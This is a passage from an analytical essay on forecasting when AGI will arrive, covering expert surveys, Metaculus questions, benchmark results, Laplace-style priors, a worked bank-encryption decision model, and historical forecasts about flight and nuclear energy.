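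Alexander's strongest evidence comes from the 2022 survey, which included some milestones that AI had already reached. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players, and three judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents expected AI to reach it in 2027. They also expected AI to write a simple sorting program in 2025, though it had done so in 2021. These goals are clear enough that vagueness can't explain the errors. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask them about something that had already happened. Alexander replies that they also gave dates four to ten years away for five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey. This is weaker evidence of carelessness, since a careful forecaster could also have failed to foresee ChatGPT.

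An experiment within the surveys separates the two explanations better. Half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and the other half gave its chance by certain years. Both halves read the same definition, so a difference in the goal can't explain any gap between their answers. In 2023, an even chance of HLMI was 17 years away based on answers in the first format and 34 years away based on answers in the second. Narrower tasks showed a similar gap. According to Alexander, people Grace asked in 2016 for the year when an image-recognition milestone would have an even chance said 2020, while those she asked for its chance by 2026 said 50 percent.

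So changing only the format can double the estimated wait. Changing from HLMI to full automation almost quadrupled it in 2023, from 24 years to 93. Much of that gap probably comes from people answering quickly about something they had hardly considered, rather than from the vagueness of the goal. Haste and vagueness may also reinforce each other, since people with no firm idea of the endpoint are more easily swayed by a change in wording. The surveys can't measure how much each contributed, because different people answered the two questions. A better test would ask the same people both questions together and let them explain their answers. If the gap vanished, carelessness would be the likely cause, but if people kept it and gave reasons, they would have had two different endpoints in mind.

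### Forecasts with written tests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids part of the problem by defining what would count before anyone forecasts. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a school-leaving exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play a video game. Its question on the "first general AI system" has harder requirements, including answering expert-level questions, solving programming problems and assembling a construction kit. As Alexander described them in 2023, both also require the system to pass a Turing test and explain its choices to judges. On 26 July 2026, the site listed forecasts of 23 August 2028 for the weaker system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900.

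Those dates are four years apart because the two lists of requirements differ, which anyone can check. But written requirements can also delay the date for reasons few people care about. If a system could do most office work but failed at the video game, the weaker question would stay open.

These questions have definite answers, so forecasts can be scored, though so far mostly on shorter-range questions. Alexander cites forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. In both groups, the site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies, but by less on the AI questions (0.88 against 1.25 on Grilo's scale). AI may be harder to forecast, or Metaculus may have asked harder questions about it.

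The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses a different test of success, the panel's own later verdict. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year and defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

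The condition is easy to overlook when comparing these dates with others. If there is an 80 percent chance of AGI this century, and half of that probability falls before 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent, though multiplying two medians gives only a rough figure. An unconditional even-chance date would be later than 2050, so the panel's forecast is further from Metaculus's than the published years suggest.

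Leaving the decision to a panel guarantees an answer even if the definition turns out to be unclear, just as a jury can decide whether a driver was careless. But the panellists are then partly forecasting how they and their colleagues will use a word.

### A test met and a goal still in dispute

Meeting an exact test may not settle whether anyone has reached the goal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored no more than about half a percent. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness that used features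 OpenAI designed for managing the model's working context.

Suppose someone had forecast in March that an AI model would score over 90 percent by the end of the year. The forecast would be right with one harness and, on these results, wrong with the other, so even a forecast of an exact score needs to specify the exact test conditions.

OpenAI said that Astra had "saturated" the test, while the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era. These positions are compatible if the test measures only one of the abilities that AGI needs. Passing would then remove only one objection to calling a machine AGI, even though failing would be enough to show that it isn't.

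In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to cover the whole goal instead. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measured this with ten equally weighted domains from a psychological theory of human abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent.

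This seems to supply the distance that was missing, according to the argument from vagueness. The score rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, or 12 points a year, and 43 points remained. At that speed an AI system would reach 100 percent in early 2029. However, both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, so the whole rise came from other domains. If nobody solves long-term memory storage, the total can't exceed 90 percent. The 2029 date also depends on every point taking the same amount of work, and the zero is a good reason to doubt that.

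The equal weights are also a choice, and someone who thinks reasoning matters more than hearing will get a different score for the same machine. The definition leaves out physical skill, so a system could score 100 percent and still fall far short of automating all labour. But critics can object to a particular weight or test, which they can't do with an undefined "AGI".

### What agreement on words would leave unsettled

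The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues concludes that unclear definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI dates but not all of it. Some forecasters give a date for the first machine with certain abilities, others for its widespread use, and others for the transformation of society that might follow. But the report also observes that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

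In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, all respondents read the same definition of HLMI, but those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave it an even chance within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it an even chance within 74 years. The two groups might still have understood the definition differently, but it is hard to see why "every task" would mean so much more to one group than to the other.

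Researchers given the same definition of a goal can still disagree about whether it has already been met. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a small poll from October 2026 in which Cybernews, an online publication, gave 103 AI researchers one definition of AGI: a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of these researchers, 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 3.9 percent thought it impossible. Some of this disagreement may still be about words, since "a wide range" could mean dozens of tasks or thousands.

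The same researchers also disagreed about what it would take to build AGI. Just over half (52.4 percent) thought it needs a fundamental discovery, while 19.4 percent thought current methods are enough and 26.2 percent thought they might be. At least three people must have said that AGI exists without saying that current methods are enough to reach it, which suggests that some respondents answered in a hurry. Whether AGI needs a fundamental discovery is a question about the route, so a better definition of AGI would not answer it.

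## How the endpoint changes what a forecast says and what it is worth

Two people can agree on what would count as success and name the same year, yet make very different forecasts because only one of them knows the route. The year they name is usually a median, the date by which each thinks there is an even chance of success. It doesn't show how wide a range of dates each has in mind, or what each should conclude if the years pass without success.

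Suppose a bank wants to know when somebody will build a machine that can break its encryption. It asks four forecasters, and each gives an even chance that this will happen within ten years.

### When the route is visible

The first forecaster knows how such a machine works and what remains to be built. It needs 1,000 working parts, and engineers add about 100 a year. If *D* is the distance and *v* the speed, the arrival time is

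T = D / v = 1,000 / 100 = 10 years

She is sure of the distance but not of the speed. Say the speed is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, meaning there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the engineers will average between 67 and 150 parts a year. Errors of this kind tend to multiply, so forecasters often assume a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the speed follows a bell curve. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

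ln T = ln D − ln v

Since *D* is fixed, ln T has the same standard deviation as ln v, which is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The middle 80 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre. Dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.28 × 0.41), which is about 1.7, gives an 80 percent range of 6 to 17 years.

The second forecaster knows just as much about the engineers but doesn't know what the bank means by "break". Reading one old message might take 333 parts, and reading all the bank's traffic as it passes might take 3,000. If the distance is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the two uncertainties are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of ln T becomes √(0.41² + 1.10²), or 1.17. The range widens to 2–45 years.

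Almost all of that width comes from the distance. If the second forecaster learned the engineers' exact speed, her range would still run from about 2.4 to 41 years. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example from AI in an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Even if the length of task that AI systems can complete keeps growing exactly on trend, he says, nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI. (These ranges assume a steady speed, and acceleration would narrow them.)

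The calculation also treats the meaning of "break" as a fact the forecaster hasn't learned yet, but the bank may never have decided what it means. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people can still plan around a goal with no sharp boundary. Hikers who see that they will have to climb through cloud are right to pack a rope for that stretch, even though the mist thickens too gradually for them to say exactly when they enter it.

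This works well when the disputed stretch is short compared with the distance left. For the bank it isn't short, because at 100 parts a year the dates for the two meanings of "break" are 27 years apart.

### When the route is hidden

For the third forecaster, the bank has settled on an exact test, but nobody knows how to build the machine. Someone might have the necessary idea next month or in forty years. The simplest way to model this is a constant hazard rate, with the same chance of success in every short period for as long as success hasn't come. For a median of ten years, the chance of still waiting after *t* years is

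P(T > t) = 2^(−t/10)

This corresponds to a hazard rate of about 7 percent a year and gives an 80 percent range of 1.5 to 33 years.

Oddly, the model implies that the expected time remaining doesn't shrink as the work goes on. For example, rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 appears takes 20 rolls on average, with about an even chance of finishing within 14. Someone who has already failed 30 times should still expect to need 20 more rolls, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. That estimate is correct even just before the roll that succeeds.

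In the same way, if five years pass without the machine, the third forecaster's median is still ten more years. A forecaster facing a constant hazard rate would honestly give the same wait every year, though people usually mean it as a criticism when they joke that fusion power is always thirty years away.

By contrast, if the first forecaster hears only that the engineers haven't finished after five years, her median estimate of the time remaining falls to about five years. In practice, she could forecast more accurately by counting the parts.

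Assuming a constant hazard rate makes very early success look too likely if the route has several steps. Suppose the machine needs four discoveries, each depending on the last and each with a constant hazard rate, and the median time to finish all four is still ten years. The chance of finishing within five years is then about 11 percent, compared with 29 percent for a single discovery. So even a rough estimate of how many steps remain can be useful.

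### When nobody knows the odds

Unlike the third forecaster, who claimed to know that the chance is about 7 percent a year, the fourth knows only that people have tried for nine years and failed.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for such cases, illustrated by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, his rule of succession gives the next trial a chance of 1/(n + 2). The chance of *m* more failures in a row is

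(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

because every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The result equals one half when m = n + 1. So after *n* years of failure, the median wait is n + 1 more years.

After nine years, the fourth forecaster's median is therefore ten more years, the same as everyone else's. If five more years pass without success, the median rises to fifteen more years, because each failed year is evidence that the problem is hard.

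| What the forecaster knows | 80% range in years | Chance within 5 years | Median wait after 5 more years without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance known, speed uncertain | 6 to 17 | 4% | 5 |
| Distance also uncertain | 2 to 45 | 28% | 10 |
| Route hidden, hazard rate known | 1.5 to 33 | 29% | 10 |
| Hazard rate unknown, nine years of failure | 1 to 90 | 33% | 15 |

A vague test and a hidden route are very similar in practice. A bank that knew only the numbers in the two middle rows could hardly tell which problem its forecaster had. But the bank can fix a vague test by making a decision, while only research can uncover a hidden route.

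### Semi-informative priors

The best-developed forecast of the fourth kind concerns AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asked what someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, could reasonably believe about when AGI will arrive. Each year this person hears only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI.

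Given 64 years of failure by 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the following year and about a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036.

Davidson thought this was much too high, because the same rule would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years. The answer also depends on the length of each trial, even though that choice changes nothing about AI. With two-year trials, the chance within the first decade would have been 83 percent, and with one-month trials it would have been 99 percent.

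To fix this, he replaced Laplace's opening 50 percent with a lower figure. If the first trial has a 1/N chance of success, then in the simplest version of his method the next trial after *n* failures has a 1/(N + n) chance, and the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is 50 percent. Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. The forecaster also has to choose when to start counting, what counts as a trial, and how strongly failures should lower the estimate.

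To choose N, Davidson compared AGI with several classes of past achievement. He listed 11 ambitious technologies and advances that scientific fields had set out to achieve. These took a median of 75 years, and he then adjusted for having listed only successes. Famous unsolved problems in mathematics each had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. He settled on a first-year chance of AGI between 1/1000 and 1/100. His central estimate of 1/300 gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

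But years are a crude measure of effort when a field is growing fast. Counting researchers' working time instead raised the figure to 8 percent, and counting computing power raised it to 15 percent. His final estimate was 8 percent by 2036, and he considered 1 to 18 percent plausible. That estimate was a weighted mixture that also allowed for AGI being impossible.

One objection is that the starting date and the class of comparison are arbitrary. Under Laplace's rule the starting date matters a great deal. Counting from 1800 gives a 7 percent chance by 2036, and counting from 2000 gives 43 percent. Davidson answers this half of the objection well. With a first-year chance of 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364, so the starting date makes little difference. Starting in 1956 gives 4.2 percent, and starting in 2000 gives 4.8 percent.

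He has no comparable answer about which class of comparison to use, and he doesn't claim to. A first-year chance of 1/50 gives 12 percent by 2036, and 1/3000 gives half a percent. He thought only figures outside that range would be hard to justify, and he called all his arguments for particular values fairly weak. The small effect of the starting date makes this worse, because if the record of failure barely changes the forecast, the forecast depends almost entirely on the first-year chance chosen.

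Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method with diagrams, as a sequence of trials that each succeed or fail. As Davidson points out, nobody has to believe in literal trials, because every choice of inputs amounts to a view about how much total effort AGI will take. For example, a first-year chance of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of AGI within 299 years of 1956, and people can argue about whether that is reasonable without mentioning trials. A commenter on the LessWrong version therefore went too far in calling the result "useless" on the grounds that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly state.

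He also compared his method with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades the two approaches agreed to within a factor of two, because by then someone who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow that there might be only one left.

Davidson admits that a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI might not change his numbers, since the comparisons are so loose. So a forecaster can use the method with a vague goal, but only because it uses so little information about the goal. The method also leaves out all evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI, which some people consider the most important evidence. The 8 percent is therefore a starting point for a forecaster who hasn't yet considered that evidence.

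### A decision that depends on the date

The bank can replace its encryption with a kind the machine couldn't break. The work takes five years and costs 10 million. If the machine arrives before the work is finished, the bank loses 100 million, and if it arrives afterwards the bank loses nothing. Ignoring interest, the expected cost of starting now, in millions, is

10 + 100 × P(T < 5)

The bank could also wait five years and then pay for the replacement only if the machine hasn't arrived by then. Doing nothing costs 100, because the machine eventually arrives in all four forecasts.

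| What the forecaster knows | Start now | Start in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Distance known, speed uncertain | 14 | 60 |
| Distance also uncertain | 38 | 57 |
| Route hidden, hazard rate known | 39 | 57 |
| Hazard rate unknown, nine years of failure | 43 | 57 |

The bank should start now in every case, so it doesn't need to know the route to make this decision. But a vaguer forecast makes early action less valuable here. Waiting five years costs the bank an extra 46 million or so when the distance is known, and only about 18 million when the route is hidden. With a hidden route, there is a 29 percent chance that the machine will arrive too soon for the new encryption to help, whatever the bank does.

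The forecasts lead to different choices when the bank considers a stopgap, such as keeping its most sensitive records off the network until the new encryption is ready. A perfect stopgap would be worth up to 4 million with a known distance and up to 29 million with a hidden route. A bank that had heard only "ten years" could not tell which figure applied.

Published forecasts lose information in the same way. Forethought gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028 and his median was 2030, but he gave a one in ten chance that it would come more than 25 years later. Ord thinks most people who heard "four years" would take it to mean between three and five.

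The bank should pay no more to learn the route than it would to learn the machine's exact arrival date. Knowing the date would change the bank's decision only if the machine were going to arrive within five years, in which case the bank would save the 10 million it would otherwise have wasted on new encryption. With a hidden route, the chance of that is 29 percent, so knowing the date is worth 2.9 million. With a known distance, it is worth about 0.4 million.

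Waiting for the answer isn't worthwhile, either. Suppose experts offered to spend a year finding the exact date, free of charge. With a hidden route, the bank's expected cost would be 40.6 million if it put off the work until they reported, compared with 39.3 million if it started now without their help. It would do better to start now and have the experts work at the same time.

The answer is worth much more when it might change the decision. Suppose the new encryption cost 80 million instead of 10 million. If the distance were known, the bank should still build it, at an expected cost of 84 million. If the route were hidden, building would have an expected cost of 109 million, so the bank would do better to accept the loss of 100 million. Learning the exact date would then be worth about 14 million, because in the 71 percent of cases where there is enough time, the bank would build and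 save 20 million. A real study of the route would be worth less, since it would still leave the speed uncertain.

### Acting without a date

The bank knew exactly how long its protection would take to build. Stuart Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) considers problems where nobody knows that. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was answering the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

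TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells his best-known version of the argument, in which a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receives an automatic out-of-office reply.

Both examples favor Russell's side because the asteroid has a date and the aliens have announced a range, so neither shows what to do about a threat that may never come. But he is right about the time needed for a solution, and the bank's figures show that a good forecast of when a threat will arrive is of little use to someone who can't forecast their own work. Suppose the new encryption is equally likely to take five years or fifteen. The chance that it will be late then rises from 4 percent to 44 percent even if the distance is known, and is 47 percent if the route is hidden.

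In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), written for the US Department of Defense, Richard Danzig argued that long-term national security forecasts will keep failing however much the methods improve, and that people will keep making them anyway. The law requires the department to produce a 20-year forecast of threats every four years. Danzig advised planners to go on forecasting but also prepare to be wrong. He recommended making decisions faster while postponing those that can wait, buying adaptable equipment that doesn't have to last for decades, and encouraging several competing designs.

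For the bank, being faster is worth much more than being better informed. When the route is hidden, if the bank could cut the work from five years to two, its chance of being too late would fall from 29 to 13 percent. That is worth about 16 million, more than five times as much as learning the exact date. When the distance is known, the same speedup is worth only 4 million.

Most of Danzig's examples are about not knowing what is coming, which can be worse than not knowing when. The department designed armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union and then used them in Iraq and Afghanistan, where its Abrams tanks burned more fuel than the local infrastructure could easily supply and roadside bombs threatened both tanks and personnel carriers. Systems for detecting a biological attack look for a short list of known germs, while attackers are gaining the ability to make new ones. In both cases,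 starting earlier would not have helped with what planners hadn't foreseen. Danzig thought planning for a range of scenarios was good practice but would not prevent such failures.

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues put more trust in scenarios. They recommend treating AGI forecasts as defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, by preparing without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also recommend basing security measures on what AI systems have been shown to do, even before the systems are sold, while help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, provided governments have already built the capacity to deliver it.

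Triggers of this kind suit the bank's first forecaster best. She can count the parts, and the bank can agree to start work when the machine has 300 of them. With a hidden route there may be nothing to count, just as thirty failed rolls of a die give no sign that the next will succeed. A trigger is also useful to the bank only if it goes off at least five years early. Separately, Sarma and colleagues worry that people may not respond. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They therefore advise against automatic "trip wires" and prefer to use such indicators to guide regular reassessment.

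One objection to all this advice is that preparation has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that the usual argument, that being unprepared is worse than being over-prepared, can justify almost any amount of spending. Too little preparation causes vivid harm that is easy to blame on someone, while the harm from too much is spread out and hard to measure, because nobody can count the inventions that a premature regulation prevented. Early rules may also favour large companies, which can afford to comply with them.

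The bank's decision looked easy partly because the machine was certain to arrive and the new encryption was certain to be the right kind. Russell's asteroid argument similarly concerns an asteroid that somebody has already seen. With a hidden route, starting now prevents an average loss of about 71 million if the threat is real and the protection fits it. Since starting now costs 10 million, it is worth doing only if the chance of both is at least one in seven. A bank facing twenty such threats, each with a one in twenty chance of being real, would spend 200 million protecting itself against all of them, to prevent expected losses of at most 100 million.

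Sarma and colleagues try to avoid this problem by favouring preparations that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as government staff who can evaluate AI systems. This approach is sensible where such preparations exist and are cheap. It helps less with expensive measures that are worthwhile only if AGI comes soon, which are the ones people argue about.

Giving up slow projects because transformative AI might arrive soon can also mean doing less good. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80 percent range from about three years to a hundred. In Forethought's essay, he considers whether to write a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives a one in five chance that such AI will arrive first, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he allows that a five-year project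 might lose as much as half its value this way and still be the best choice, if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quicker one.

Ord doesn't think this excuses anyone from preparing for an early arrival. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year can't act as if it won't erupt just because the experts say it might not. But one person doesn't have to prepare for every date, as long as people don't all plan for the same year. Ord would have some people work on what can help within a year or two, and others on treaties and institutions that take a decade.

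## Flight and nuclear energy: forecasts before and after the mechanism was understood

The bank's four forecasters all knew how much they didn't know, but real forecasters may not. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued that people who call a technology decades away mostly mean that they can't see how to build it, and that they would say the same if somebody else were about to finish it.

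### The argument and its premises

Yudkowsky's argument runs roughly like this:

1. "I don't see how to do it" feels the same two years before a breakthrough as it does fifty years before.
2. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and nearly everyone else, including most experts, knows less.
3. To know that a goal is decades away, a forecaster must know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to get, and people rarely know this before the end.
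4. Therefore confident forecasts more than a year or two ahead are rarely possible, except perhaps for people inside the leading project.

He added that experts judge difficulty by how hard the work is with this year's tools, although later researchers will have better ones.

If experts are as likely to say "I don't see how" two years before a technology arrives as fifty years before, hearing them say it is no reason to favour either timeline. Yudkowsky didn't claim it was a sign that the technology is near. He thought the best forecasters would have said "could be tomorrow, could be decades" all along, much like someone who assumes a constant hazard rate. He was writing about AGI, but most of his evidence came from flight and nuclear energy, and it can be checked against the original documents.

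### Wilbur Wright in 1901

According to Yudkowsky, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives Wilbur's estimate as a thousand years.

The fifty-year and thousand-year forecasts both come from the Wright brothers. Aviation Quotations traces the fifty years to a speech Wilbur gave in Paris in November 1908. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes a written account in which he recalled predicting that men would fly some day but not "within our lifetime". Orville later remembered the forecast as a thousand years. Wilbur was 34 in 1901 and Orville had just turned 30, so fifty years and "our lifetime" are much the same forecast.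 A thousand years is far longer, and Mississippi State University compares it to a fish that grows with each telling. All three versions date from after the brothers had flown.

Wilbur had reason to be pessimistic, because the brothers' 1901 glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated and sometimes turned the opposite way from the one he intended. But the lecture he gave to engineers in Chicago on 18 September, about four weeks after leaving camp, suggests he didn't think flight was fifty years off. In the published text, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), he sorted the difficulties into wings, power, and balance and steering. He thought engineers had already largely solved the first two. A machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground, and failed only because nobody could balance and steer it. Once somebody solved that problem, he said, "the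 age of flying machines will have arrived".

Wright named a crucial missing piece 27 months before the first flight, which counts against the premise that people rarely know what is missing. Within a few weeks he had gone from near despair to describing a single remaining problem. It was the main obstacle, but he underestimated two others. That autumn the brothers tested more than 200 wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel and found the published figures for air pressure so unreliable that they compiled their own. They also had to work out how to design an efficient propeller.

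In the same month, the astronomer Simon Newcomb told readers of *McClure's Magazine* that a machine able to carry even one man where he wanted to go would need a new metal or a new force. An outsider would have struggled to tell whose list to trust, since Newcomb was one of the most eminent scientists in America and Wright was a bicycle maker. *They Wouldn't Believe* recounts that even after the Wrights had flown, Americans dismissed the reports partly because scientists like Newcomb had explained why flight was impossible. This episode fits Yudkowsky's premise about the best-informed people very well.

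Public evidence also showed that one obstacle, engine weight, was shrinking. Octave Chanute, the glider designer who introduced Wright's lecture, reported that the lightest steam engines had dropped from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years. A forecaster could have measured this progress without knowing how to steer an aircraft. Chanute concluded only that there was "some hope" of flight for limited purposes.

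### The *New York Times* and the million years

On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac, the *New York Times* published an editorial called *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The Wrights flew 69 days later. *If Anyone Builds It* claims that the newspaper "confidently asserted" that flight would take a million years.

The editorial writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings would need a thousand years to fly easily, and one with no wings ten thousand. The writer concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might build a flying machine in one to ten million years, if they could change the relation between the weight and strength of materials. The writer also joked that Langley's pilot had worn a cork jacket to keep warm in the upper atmosphere. The editorial was sarcasm about an expensive failure, and it shows how newspapers talked about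 flight rather than what anyone had calculated.

On 10 December, the newspaper seriously urged Langley to stop wasting time and money on flying machines, in an editorial quoted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011). Opinion was divided even then. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine article of the time, described the hostile newspaper comment as more regrettable than the failure itself.

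### Rutherford's "moonshine" and Fermi's ten per cent

At a scientific meeting in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford used the word "moonshine" for the idea of getting energy by firing protons at atoms with an accelerator. Yudkowsky wrote that Rutherford was talking about net energy from atomic fission, which nobody discovered until 1938. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) calls Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable in context and compares the accelerator idea to fuelling an engine with antimatter made at CERN. In a longer newspaper version of his words, included in the collection *Ernest Rutherford*, he added that the knowledge might be of practical value some day, though "there is no indication of it yet."

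Rutherford gave no date. He was right that bombarding atoms in this way uses far more energy than it releases, but people later quoted him as if he had ruled out atomic power by any method. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard thought of another method, a nuclear chain reaction, while crossing a London street in the same month as Rutherford's statement.

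In a chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. If each split leads to two more, there are about a thousand splits after ten steps and a million after twenty. Szilard spent five years looking for an element that would sustain such a reaction.

In reminiscences dictated many years later and published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Enrico Fermi saw a ten per cent chance that splitting uranium released neutrons, which would make a chain reaction possible. Around the end of January 1939, shortly after news of fission reached America, Szilard wanted physicists to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret. His colleague Isidor Rabi passed this on to Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" When the two men asked him why, Fermi said the release of neutrons was only a "remote possibility", and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote,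 he said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent isn't remote if they might die of it.

Yudkowsky turned Fermi's ten per cent estimate into 90 per cent confidence that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. The arithmetic is fair, but Fermi was guessing at a fact that nobody had yet measured. He had thought of the possibility independently and was preparing an experiment to test it. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon, and Fermi's own experiment soon confirmed them. This one outcome does not show that ten per cent was a bad estimate, since events given a ten per cent chance should happen about one time in ten. Yudkowsky also recalled Fermi saying that nuclear power was fifty years off, but admitted that he had lost the source.

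Szilard's own behaviour is better evidence for Yudkowsky's argument. He had believed in the chain reaction for longer than anyone, but on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on it because he couldn't make it work. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up the experiment that revealed fission, the reaction Szilard needed. He cancelled the withdrawal five weeks later.

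### After fission

The discovery of fission did not immediately allow anyone to forecast when nuclear energy would arrive. Even after the March experiments, physicists didn't know whether enough neutrons would survive to keep a reaction going. *Statement of the Problem*, a chapter of the official American history on the Nuclear Weapon Archive, lists what can happen to a neutron. It can escape, be absorbed by uranium or impurities without causing fission, or cause another fission. The reaction continues only if the new neutrons from fission outnumber those lost. This is difficult in natural uranium because only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily.

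In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. The letter didn't predict when a bomb would be built, and it suggested that one might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to travel by ship. *If Anyone Builds It* uses this letter to argue that even the first person to foresee a technology can't say when it will arrive. That was true of Szilard in 1939, but within about two years others could give a date.

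In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a sphere of pure uranium-235 with a radius of 2.1 centimetres, weighing about 600 grams, could sustain an explosive reaction. They proposed a bomb of about one kilogram. A bare sphere actually needs about 50 kilograms. They had assumed that fast neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than they do, which made their radius too small by a factor of about four. Since mass grows with the cube of the radius, that alone made the mass too small by a factor of more than sixty. Their memorandum gave no date for a bomb, but it made one seem closer, because a government could plan to build a weapon that needed only kilograms of material.

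The British government set up the MAUD Committee to examine the idea of a uranium bomb. In July 1941 its members concluded that a bomb would need about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 and would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant producing a kilogram a day would cost £5 million. They wrote that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 if no major unforeseen difficulty arose.

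The United States tested the first atomic bomb, which used plutonium, on 16 July 1945. The Hiroshima bomb, which used uranium, as the committee had proposed, was ready about two weeks later, so the committee's date was about a year and a half too early. The bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. The American plant that used the committee's preferred separation method cost around $500 million, or about £125 million at the exchange rate of the time, which was 25 times the committee's estimate.

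Slow decisions caused part of the delay. The US Army didn't take charge of the work until the summer of 1942, a year after the British report, and then needed three years. An American committee of the National Academy of Sciences made a better forecast in November 1941. It estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and expected bombs in three or four years if the country made every possible effort. The actual amount and time both fell within these ranges. In December 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote that the first uranium bomb would be ready around 1 August 1945, and it was ready on 31 July.

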